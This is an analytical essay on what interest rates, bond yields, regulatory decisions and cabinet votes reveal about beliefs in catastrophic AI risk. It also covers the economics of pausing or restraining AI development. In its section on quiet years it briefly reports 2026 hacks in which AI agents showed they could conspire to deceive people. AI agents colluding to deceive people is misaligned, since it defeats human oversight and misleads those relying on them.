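A rate of 7% is consistent both with investors expecting AI to triple the growth rate and with investors thinking AI has a 4% chance each year of killing them, so an observer can't infer from the 7% which of these they believe.

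A low rate seems more informative, because it counts against both. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. This resembles the implicit-odds argument, with investors in place of officials, and has a similar weakness. It works only if nothing else about AI pushes rates down. But people who don't know whether AI will enrich or impoverish them may save more as a precaution, which would lower rates.

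Chow and colleagues later found some evidence for the basic link by comparing countries. Medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But in an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

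### Bond yields around new models

The newest tests look at changes in interest rates instead of their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the interest rates that buyers of the bonds receive, fell after the releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Under standard theory, impressive releases should have raised these yields if investors took transformative AI seriously.

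Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and adjusting for the number of bonds examined, they found that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. A different test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, gave 8%. With 30 trading days on either side, the figures were 13% and 15%, which is weak evidence.

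The pattern is clearer when they divide the releases by how forecasts changed around them. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the median predicted date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17. The falls remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic news, but dropping some combinations of two or three releases made them statistically insignificant.

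Inferring what investors had come to believe is much harder. In a simple model in which one representative investor sets all prices, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the model, like the table above, multiplies growth by two. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs more money. An extra dollar is worthless in both cases, so both affect bond prices in the same way.

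Both readings are hard to believe. Under one, 30 average releases would together have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, while AI improved enormously. Under the other, they would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising that probability, investors must have put it at least that high before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, and then found each new model reassuring.

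Andrews and Farboodi tested part of the second reading by comparing ordinary government bonds with bonds that protect the holder against inflation and mature on the same date. If only the chance that money becomes worthless had changed, the ratio of the two bonds' prices would have stayed the same, because neither bond is any use to its owner in that case. But at long maturities the ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to the protected ones, so a change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only explanation. Investors may also have lowered their forecasts of inflation. The test doesn't measure how likely investors think extinction is, since the ratio depends only on what they expect if money keeps its value.

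Other economists have explained falling yields without assuming that people expect less growth. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca built a model with different kinds of households in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi write that in this kind of model, good news about AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds save more because they expect to consume less. If this is right, low rates are not evidence against transformative AI.

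In the earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) found a reason for rates to rise. The paper assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete for wealth beforehand, so even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially. Two people with the same forecast of AI progress could therefore predict opposite movements in rates because they disagree about who will own the AI labour.

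Andrews and Farboodi mention two other possible explanations: the gains from AI may go to rich people who save a lot, or faster growth may make government debt safer. They also report that a 2026 follow-up study by Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. They conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right. The falls in yields are reasonable evidence that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors expect it to go well.

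Share prices have the same problem. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) offers a model, written mostly by AI agents under Chen's direction, in which investors buy AI companies' shares as insurance against AI taking away much of their income. High share prices could then reflect how badly investors would need the money as well as how likely they think that loss is.

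## Can a government be treated as one chooser with one belief?

Economists have also used governments' choices to try to infer what governments want. They have mostly focused on officials' values, because they could take officials' beliefs from published risk estimates.

### Inferring values from many decisions

McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, examined how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. He looked for a rule that would explain the choices, in that the agency behaved as if it followed the rule. He could then test how much weight the agency gave to a road's indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced the route.

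Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, applied a similar idea to risks. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a pesticide's dangers against its benefits, separately for each crop it is used on. The researchers analysed 242 of these decisions, made between 1975 and 1989, about pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA banned about two-fifths of the uses. In many cases it had published estimates of the cancer risk to people who apply the pesticide and people who eat the crop, and of how much growers would lose in the first year after a ban.

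Cropper and colleagues estimated how far each of these figures changed the probability of a ban. If preventing one more cancer case makes a ban more likely by the same amount as cutting growers' losses by $35 million, the agency is in effect willing to impose $35 million of losses to prevent a case. This calculation makes sense only if the agency trades risks against costs. The researchers found no good evidence for the view, held by some people, that regulators ban anything above a fixed level of risk, whatever the cost.

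The EPA valued preventing a cancer case at about $35 million among people who applied pesticides and $60,000 among people who ate the crop. Both estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the first was about half its size, and the risk to consumers had a statistically significant effect in only one of three versions of the analysis.

For the decision inequality, the researchers used the published risks to work out how much a ban would reduce the probability of cancer, and the growers' losses to measure its cost. The only unknown was the value of avoiding a cancer case, which they could estimate because the EPA had made many similar decisions, banning some uses but not others.

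But this method assumes that officials believed their own agency's risk figures. The estimates for consumers usually assumed that farmers treated every acre of the crop and that food contained the largest residue the law allowed. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials may have discounted these figures because they were widely known to be too high. If officials valued every cancer case at $35 million, they must have thought the true risk to consumers was about 1/580 of the published figure. Or they may have valued a consumer's case at 1/24 of an applicator's and also divided the published risk by 24. The decisions fit all these explanations equally well.

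Officials may also have had a reason to value the cases differently. The median lifetime cancer risk from one use of a pesticide was 1 in 100,000 for an applicator and 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. People often care more about protecting a few identifiable victims from a large risk than about protecting millions from a tiny one.

*An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later study from the University of Maryland, extended this approach to 2,722 uses of older pesticides that the EPA had to review. An observer of AI policy has no comparable record, because decisions about restraining AI are few and unlike one another, and governments seldom publish a probability of catastrophe with them. To infer the government's belief, the observer would also need the stakes, cost and efficacy of each policy across a long series of decisions.

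Researchers sometimes study many decisions and still find only a weak rule behind them. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities*, studied how Norwegian officials ranked competing road projects in each county. Costs and benefits had only a marginal influence on the rankings, and officials gave more weight to costs than to benefits. Models that included other features of the projects still explained only a fairly small share of the choices.

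### The price of a year of life

The 600-fold difference in the pesticide study comes from one agency applying one law, and the differences across all life-saving measures are much larger. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

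The list includes any method of preventing early deaths, so it doesn't show that the government was willing to pay every price on it. A follow-up by Tengs, John Graham and others at Harvard examined national spending on 185 measures. In one example from this work, cited by the NCPA, an American think tank, controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, which comes to $5.4 million per year of life saved.

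These differences affect any attempt to infer a probability. Suppose a government refuses to spend $42 billion on a policy that would remove a tenth of the probability of a catastrophe that would destroy 100 million years of life. To calculate the highest credence that fits the refusal, an observer has to decide how much the government values a year of life. It seems reasonable to use what the government pays to save a year of life elsewhere, but the answer depends on which spending the observer looks at.

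| Source of the value | Value of a year of life | Loss from the catastrophe | Highest credence that fits the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median medical measure | $19,000 | $1.9 trillion | 22% |
| Median of all measures | $42,000 | $4.2 trillion | 10% |
| Median measure against injuries | $48,000 | $4.8 trillion | 9% |
| Median toxin control | $2.8 million | $280 trillion | 0.15% |

If a year of life were valued at $10 billion, the ceiling would be about 1 in 2.4 million. The observer could therefore use the same facts about the catastrophe and the policy to conclude either that the government may think the catastrophe fairly likely or that it thinks the catastrophe almost impossible.

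Some of the variation may be sensible. For example, Cropper and colleagues note that people may care more about risks they didn't choose. But then the observer has to know how the government would classify this catastrophe, and there may be no similar decision to consult.

### Two ministers who vote the same way

Even if a government valued lives consistently, its members could disagree about both the probability of a catastrophe and its stakes. Suppose two ministers are voting on a law that costs 1 unit (say, $100 billion). Minister A thinks the law would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and puts the loss from the catastrophe at 100 units. Minister B thinks the law would lower the probability by 15 percentage points but puts the loss at 5 units.

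| | Reduction in probability | Loss | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | 0.5 points | 100 | 0.5 | no |
| Minister B | 15 points | 5 | 0.75 | no |
| Average belief and average value | 7.75 points | 52.5 | 4.07 | yes |

Both ministers vote against the law, although a single chooser with their average belief and average value would think it worth four times its cost. An observer who knew the average loss was 52.5 and treated the cabinet as one chooser would infer from the vote that the cabinet expected the law to lower the probability by at most 1.9 percentage points (1 / 52.5). The ministers' average estimate is four times that, and B's is almost eight times.

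Giving the ministers unequal weights may not solve the problem. Suppose the cabinet also votes on a second law, which also costs 1 and deals with a different catastrophe. A thinks the law would lower the probability of that catastrophe by 15 points and puts the loss at 5, while B's figures are 0.5 points and 100. Both ministers reject this law too. A single chooser who used weighted averages of their views, with the same weights for both laws, would reject both only if one minister had at least 96% of the weight on beliefs and about 98% of the weight on values. Any real compromise between the ministers would lead the chooser to adopt at least one law that both oppose.

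Decision theorists have proved that the problem is general. It does not arise when a group's members agree on the probabilities, because the group can then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as John Harsanyi showed in 1955. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result in 1979 for groups whose members disagree about probabilities as well as values, and Philippe Mongin proved one in 1995 within Savage's framework. These results apply to a group that must maximise expected utility and satisfy the Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. When the members' beliefs and values both differ, the group can generally meet these requirements only by adopting one member's preferences, which makes that member a dictator.

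### Does unanimity matter if the reasons differ?

Many theorists have responded by questioning the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. They can't both be right. On their average beliefs, each has a 50% chance, and whoever wins, the average utility is −2. The Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel because both men do, but Gilboa and colleagues don't think the men's agreement justifies that preference.

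In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He argues that people's preferences alone don't give an impartial observer a reason to prefer anything. The observer has to consider the reasons behind them, and agreement has no force if those reasons conflict. His argument doesn't require anyone to be irrational. The two ministers both reason correctly from their own beliefs and values, and they agree about the law only because their disagreements cancel out.

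Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition. The group has to be indifferent between two options only when every member is indifferent between them and the members agree about all the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs, though some of the weights could be negative without further conditions. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Each member is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also think the event is 50% likely.

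On this view, a cabinet can have a credence after all. Because the ministers disagree about how much the law would lower the probability, the cabinet doesn't have to follow their opposition and could adopt the averages and pass the law. But this is a theory of how the cabinet should decide. If the ministers vote, they will reject the law, and an observer who infers a credence from the vote won't find the average.

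The weaker condition has its own problem, which *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls complementary ignorance. Suppose a power plant is in danger if two dials show the same colour, red or green. One inspector has seen only the first dial and another only the second. Each thinks the plant is 50% likely to be in danger, so the condition requires the group to think so too. But if the inspectors compared notes, they would know whether it was. Officials in different departments could similarly agree on a low probability because none of them has seen all the evidence.

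Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test. They point out that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't, so unanimous agreement should count only if some belief, held by everyone, would justify the choice for each of them. The duel fails this test because no single belief gives both men a good chance of winning. The ministers' vote passes because, if they both thought that the law would lower the probability by half a point, A would value it at 0.5 and B at 0.025, and both would still reject it. Unlike the first test, this one gives the ministers' agreement some weight.

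A third proposal requires a group to respect unanimity only when its members have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and co-authors showed in 2016 that such a group may have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, as long as each is a weighted average of probabilities that its members hold. A cabinet like this might believe only that the law would lower the probability by somewhere between 0.5 and 15 points.

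### Votes, lobbying and blame

Both ministers were trying to do what was best for the public. Real politicians also care about elections, and researchers can sometimes measure how much. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) studies the plans for California's high-speed railway, which 52.6% of voters approved in a 2008 referendum. The paper models how the railway would affect incomes in 7,866 neighbourhoods, estimates how much the expected gains influenced local votes, and compares the planned stations with other possible locations. If moving a station would have raised total income but lost votes, and the planners left it where it was, they must have valued those votes more than the extra income.

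Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that the planners would give up as much as 0.89% in total income gains for one more percentage point of support. Planners who didn't care about votes would have put stations closer to the big cities, where people were likely to support the railway anyway. This would have raised the railway's projected benefits, before construction costs, by 15% to 25%. But the researchers calculated the 0.89% by assuming that the planners believed the 2008 cost projections. If they assume instead that the planners believed the more realistic 2022 projections, the figure falls to 0.14%. The value they infer for support changes more than sixfold depending on which belief they assume.

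An official's own interests can remove the ceiling that the decision inequality puts on credence. In an earlier example, refusing a $200 billion policy implied a credence of at most 2%. Now suppose the minister gives a dollar of the policy's cost fifty times as much weight as a dollar of loss from the catastrophe. She might do so because the costs would fall on her supporters before the next election, while the catastrophe would probably come after she had left office. The ceiling then rises fiftyfold to 100%, so her refusal is compatible with any credence. A minister who feared blame for a disaster might instead pay for protection against one she thought very unlikely.

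Lobbying makes the inference harder because it can change either what officials believe or what they stand to lose. In the pesticide study, environmental groups commented on 73% of the uses that the EPA banned and 33% of those it allowed. Growers' organisations commented on 4% of the banned uses and 14% of the allowed ones. These comments were associated with the decisions even after Cropper and colleagues took the estimated risks and benefits into account. A group might have given the EPA new evidence about a pesticide, or it might have threatened political trouble. The groups also chose when to comment. Environmental groups were more likely to comment if a pesticide endangered marine life, and growers' organisations if a ban would cost growers more, so those risks and costs may explain some of lobbying's apparent influence.

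A group's silence is ambiguous too. None of the environmental groups commented while the EPA was run by Anne Burford, whom many people regarded as hostile to their cause. The researchers suggest that the groups may have thought commenting was futile.

A vote may not even show which option the voter prefers. Mongin notes that a candidate might win every vote even though some voters preferred a rival, typically because they voted tactically. Legislators can likewise vote against a protective law they want, because they hope for a stronger one next year or have promised a colleague their vote in return for support on another issue.

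### Goals and mistakes

Governments also make mistakes, which creates a deeper problem than self-interest does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a chooser in two parts. A reward function gives a number for how much the chooser wants to take each action in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the chooser's skills and biases, including any false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knew exactly what the chooser would do in every situation could work out the two parts.

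The observer couldn't, because every possible reward function fits the behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, since one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the chooser wants. If a government never does anything about a catastrophe, for example, all of these descriptions fit:

| What the government wants | How it turns its wishes into action |
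|---|---|
| To do nothing, for its own sake | It always does what it most wants |
| Nothing in particular | It would do nothing whatever it wanted |
| To take action at every opportunity | It always does what it least wants |

The paper's main result is that we can't exclude these absurd descriptions by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to describe realistic goals and a collection of human biases. It also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the chooser's goals and its way of pursuing them are both reversed. The argument depends partly on which programming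 language we use, and they can only show that it should hold for any reasonable one.

They conclude that the observer has to make "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they pursue it, and that observation can't supply these. People make such assumptions about one another constantly, though, and often agree about who is being irrational. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that officials don't want a catastrophe. But with that assumption alone, we still can't tell a government that thinks a catastrophe unlikely from one that thinks it likely and is handling it badly.

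The rescaling argument in Savage's theory applies even to a perfectly rational chooser. If the chooser may also make mistakes, inaction no longer puts any strict limit on credence, even when the observer knows the loss, the cost and the efficacy. Inaction can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how reliably governments do what they think best. Suppose governments that consider a policy worthwhile adopt it only half the time, and governments that don't consider it worthwhile never adopt it. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a government considers the policy worthwhile should be 33% confident after seeing it decline. If governments adopted policies they considered worthwhile 95% of the time, the observer's confidence should fall to about 5%.

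### A credence that predicts

People often have good reason to talk about what governments think. A company that wants to know whether its product will be legal next year may not care what any minister privately believes. McFadden's method requires only that an agency behave as if it followed a rule. Similarly, an observer can say that a government acts as if a catastrophe were 1% likely, and judge that description by how well it predicts what the government does next. The description might stay accurate after the ministers leave, if their successors face the same laws and voters.

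The phrase can have a more definite meaning when an agency publishes an estimate of a risk and its officials base their decisions on it. We can then reasonably call that estimate the government's credence. The pesticide decisions came close to this, although the officials may not have fully believed the figures.

Describing a government as one chooser can predict its decisions well even when the description doesn't match anyone's opinion. Suppose a law passes only if both ministers support it. Minister A supports it at any cost below 0.5 and Minister B at any cost below 0.75, so it passes at any cost below 0.5. An observer could describe the cabinet as a single chooser who puts the loss at 52.5 and thinks the law would lower the loss's probability by just under 1 percentage point. This description would predict the result correctly at every cost, but so would a loss of 5 and a reduction of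 10 points, so the correct predictions are little evidence for either number separately.

Describing the government as a single chooser is much less reliable when beliefs change. Suppose scientists persuade both ministers that the law would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 points. For the single chooser with a loss of 52.5, this reduction is five times the previous figure and makes the law worth about 2.6, so the observer will expect it to pass at a cost of 1. Minister A now supports the law, which is worth 5 to her. But B had expected a reduction of 15 points and now values the law at only 0.25, so it fails again. The evidence has made the law harder to pass, since it will now pass only at a cost below 0.25. To win B's vote at a cost of 1, the law's supporters would have to convince her that the catastrophe would be at least four times as bad as she thinks.

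## Which explanations fit a decision not to act on AI?

A government that declines to restrain AI may think a catastrophe unlikely, put a low value on the loss, find restraint too expensive, or doubt that restraint would work. Each of these lowers one side of the decision inequality or raises the other. The government may also want to learn more before it acts, but the inequality leaves this out because it compares acting now with never acting. Officials or scholars have argued for each of these positions since 2025. For simplicity, this comparison treats the government as having one credence and one set of values, although cabinet members often disagree.

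### How much would protection be worth?

Jones (2025) gives the most useful estimates of the magnitudes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent a death. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

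Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway, and asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

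| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones's formula uses only the product of the risk, the removable share and the value of life, so halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life. If a country spent 8.3% of GDP on AI safety, an observer couldn't tell from the budget whether it had halved the risk or the value of life.

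The same is true of a country that spends nothing. If we keep Jones's other assumptions, zero is the best budget when the risk is 0.2% instead of 1%, when a life is worth $2 million instead of $10 million, or when spending can remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, essentially those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. These figures cover only spending on safety. A law that restrains AI may cost much more, because the output of the restrained AI is also lost.

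### Thinking the catastrophe unlikely

President Trump has stated this view bluntly, saying of a robot takeover, "That's not going to happen" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic study of how societies learn about dangerous technologies, makes a more careful argument. It judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

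How far quiet years should lower someone's credence in a catastrophe depends on whether a catastrophe would give early warning. Suppose an official starts with a 10% credence that one is coming, and thinks three quiet years are 50% likely if it is and 90% likely if it isn't. After three quiet years, her credence should fall to about 6%. If she instead thinks quiet years are equally likely in both cases, it should stay at 10%. The years since 2023 have not been entirely quiet, though. Garekar mentions a series of hacks in 2026 in which AI agents showed that they could conspire to deceive people.

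A moderately low credence also can't explain inaction by itself. With Jones's other assumptions, a credence of 0.2% would justify spending nothing, but 0.5% would already justify spending 8.3% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner used a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even with Yann LeCun's estimates, which are at the very bottom of the range among AI experts. An official who accepts these models' other inputs, and spends nothing purely because she thinks the catastrophe unlikely, must therefore put the risk at least 25 times lower than the median surveyed researcher does. She may well do so, but it seems at least as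 likely that she disputes the other inputs.

### Valuing the loss less

The best defence of a low valuation is that a democratic government answers to people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments gave full weight to everyone who might live in future, they would have to reduce the risk of extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policies on this argument. An official can therefore reject a very expensive measure against extinction because she gives little weight to future people, whatever probability she assigns to extinction.

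But Jones's 15.8% figure already excludes future generations, so an official who counts only living people still needs another reason to spend nothing. Including one future generation the size of today's population nearly doubles the figure.

She might discount the future. At 7% a year, a loss ten years away counts for about half as much as a loss today. But halving the value of a life only lowered Jones's budget to 8.3%.

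Discounting also makes AI's benefits less valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive matter. It finds that if AI only made lives longer, a higher discount rate would favour launching later. The centuries of extra life that AI might bring would lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon would count almost as much as before. If AI also made life much better, a higher discount rate could favour launching sooner, because impatient people would not want to wait for the improvement. We therefore can't assume that a short-sighted government will oppose restraint.

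Officials may also ignore losses abroad. Suppose a safety programme costs 10 and would bring each of ten countries a benefit of 5. A country that counts only its own benefit won't pay for the programme alone, although the total benefit is 50. But if all ten countries offered to pay 1 each, even that country would join. Ignoring losses abroad matters most for small countries. For the United States, Jones's calculation already compares the value of American lives with American incomes, so adding foreigners' lives would only increase the budget.

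### Fearing the cost of restraint

Officials usually describe the cost of restraint as losing a race, as Trump did when he said "Whoever wins AI, wins". Bostrom makes a more surprising argument about cost, which concerns the people whom advanced AI might save. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

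(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. An official who accepted this argument could oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence while thinking it 90% likely to kill everyone. Even if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, she could accept a risk of up to 33%.

Few officials are likely to reason this way. The calculation gives no weight to whether humanity continues after the people now alive, which many of those people care about a great deal. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that extra years matter less to people when they already have many. Even if the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk is still 83%.

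A temporary pause is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of safety research would reduce it to 16%. The chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of one in 20. About one person in 40 would die during the year, so the gain is large enough to justify waiting. If the research would reduce the risk only to 19%, the relative gain would be one in 80, which is too small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a similar condition when nobody knows how productive the research will be. For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His argument therefore does little to justify a government's failure to prepare for a pause.

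Economic growth alone is a weaker reason to accept a large risk. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an earlier model by Jones implies that explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if AI also greatly extends life, or if people's utility is close to logarithmic. Logarithmic utility means every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If each doubling adds much less than the one before, people gain little from enormous wealth and should not risk their lives for it.

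Losing a race might also do less harm than officials fear. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race doesn't guarantee economic, social or military benefits, because a country also needs a way to turn better AI into an advantage. But to explain a government's decision, we need to know how much harm its officials expect from losing, even if they are wrong.

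### Doubting that restraint would work

Some people refuse to support a pause because they think others would ignore it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could upset the balance of power between countries and help terrorists cause a catastrophe. But a summary of their argument, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that voluntary pauses by industry can't change the race between governments for military dominance. The three instead propose deterrence, with countries threatening to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. Their rejection of voluntary pauses therefore doesn't show that they think the danger is small.

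Restrictions may also be hard to enforce at home. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a research agenda on slowing AI. According to the agenda, a government can monitor or tax computer chips and researchers' time because only one company can use a given chip or hour of work at once. Trained models and algorithms are extraordinarily difficult to control because anyone can copy them cheaply. The agenda also warns that computing power might get cheaper during a slowdown, so developers could advance abruptly when it ended. In that case, the slowdown would delay some of the danger without removing it.

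Doubts about whether pausing would help can keep a race going even when everyone in it sees the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so if the two are level and one pauses while the other races, the pause removes none of the risk.

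Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 2%. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year, both firms would be better off keeping pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race can't get this result by slowing down on its own.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own strategy. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, keeping pace is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. Two pairs of firms with the same credences and stakes could therefore behave in opposite ways because they have different expectations about their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, an observer who sees the two countries race can infer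 that they don't consider the risk high enough to rule out racing, but not that they consider it low.

### Waiting to learn more

A government may also delay a worthwhile policy because it expects to know more later. *Metis AI* (2026) credits Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher with showing in 1974 that remaining free to change course has value when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Similarly, according to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company considering an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally want more than a small expected profit before it commits.

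Suppose a policy costs 10 and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 200. If the government acts now, the policy will cut the probability of catastrophe by 50%. If it waits, it will find out in advance whether the catastrophe is coming, but by then the policy will cut the probability by only 40%. By waiting, the government avoids spending 10 on a danger that turns out not to exist.

If the government's credence is 20%, acting now is worth

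0.2 × 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 10,

and waiting is worth

0.2 × (0.4 × 200 − 10) = 14.

The government should wait, even though acting now is clearly better than never acting. At credence p, acting now is worth 100p − 10 and waiting is worth 70p. Acting now is better than never acting whenever p is above 10%, so an observer who used the decision inequality would infer from the government's inaction that its credence was at most 10%. But waiting is better than acting now until p reaches 33%, so the government's credence could be as high as 33%.

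| Efficacy if the government waits | Credence above which it should act now |
|---|---|
| 50% (waiting does no harm) | none, because it should always wait |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% |

The government should also be less willing to wait if it might learn the truth too late. Suppose it has only a 50% chance of learning the truth before the catastrophe, and otherwise has no chance to act. Waiting is then worth 35p, and the government should act now at any credence above about 15%. Economists who study climate change have reached a similar conclusion. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

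Remaining free to change course can be a reason to act as well as to wait. A government has a reason to delay AI regulations that would be hard to repeal. But a dangerous technology may be even harder to withdraw, and *Technology Speed Limits* points out that restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. The government in the example should also act sooner if the policy is easy to reverse. If, on learning that there was no danger, it could recover 6 of the 10 it had spent, it should act now at any credence above 17%.

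RAND, an American research organisation, offered the United States advice of this kind in 2026. Clark reports that it recommended a strategy called "Freedom of Action" because nobody knows how the development of superintelligence will go. RAND's main uncertainties are how close the danger is, whether people could coexist with superintelligence, whether countries could agree to restrain AI, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress other countries' programmes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and giving its leaders as many long-term options as possible, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

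A government following this advice would still prepare. Clark lists investment in safety research, ways to see who is using large amounts of computing power, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also favours preparing now to slow AI development later, although it warns that governments shouldn't decide lightly to slow it. A government that spends nothing on such preparations can hardly claim to be following this strategy.

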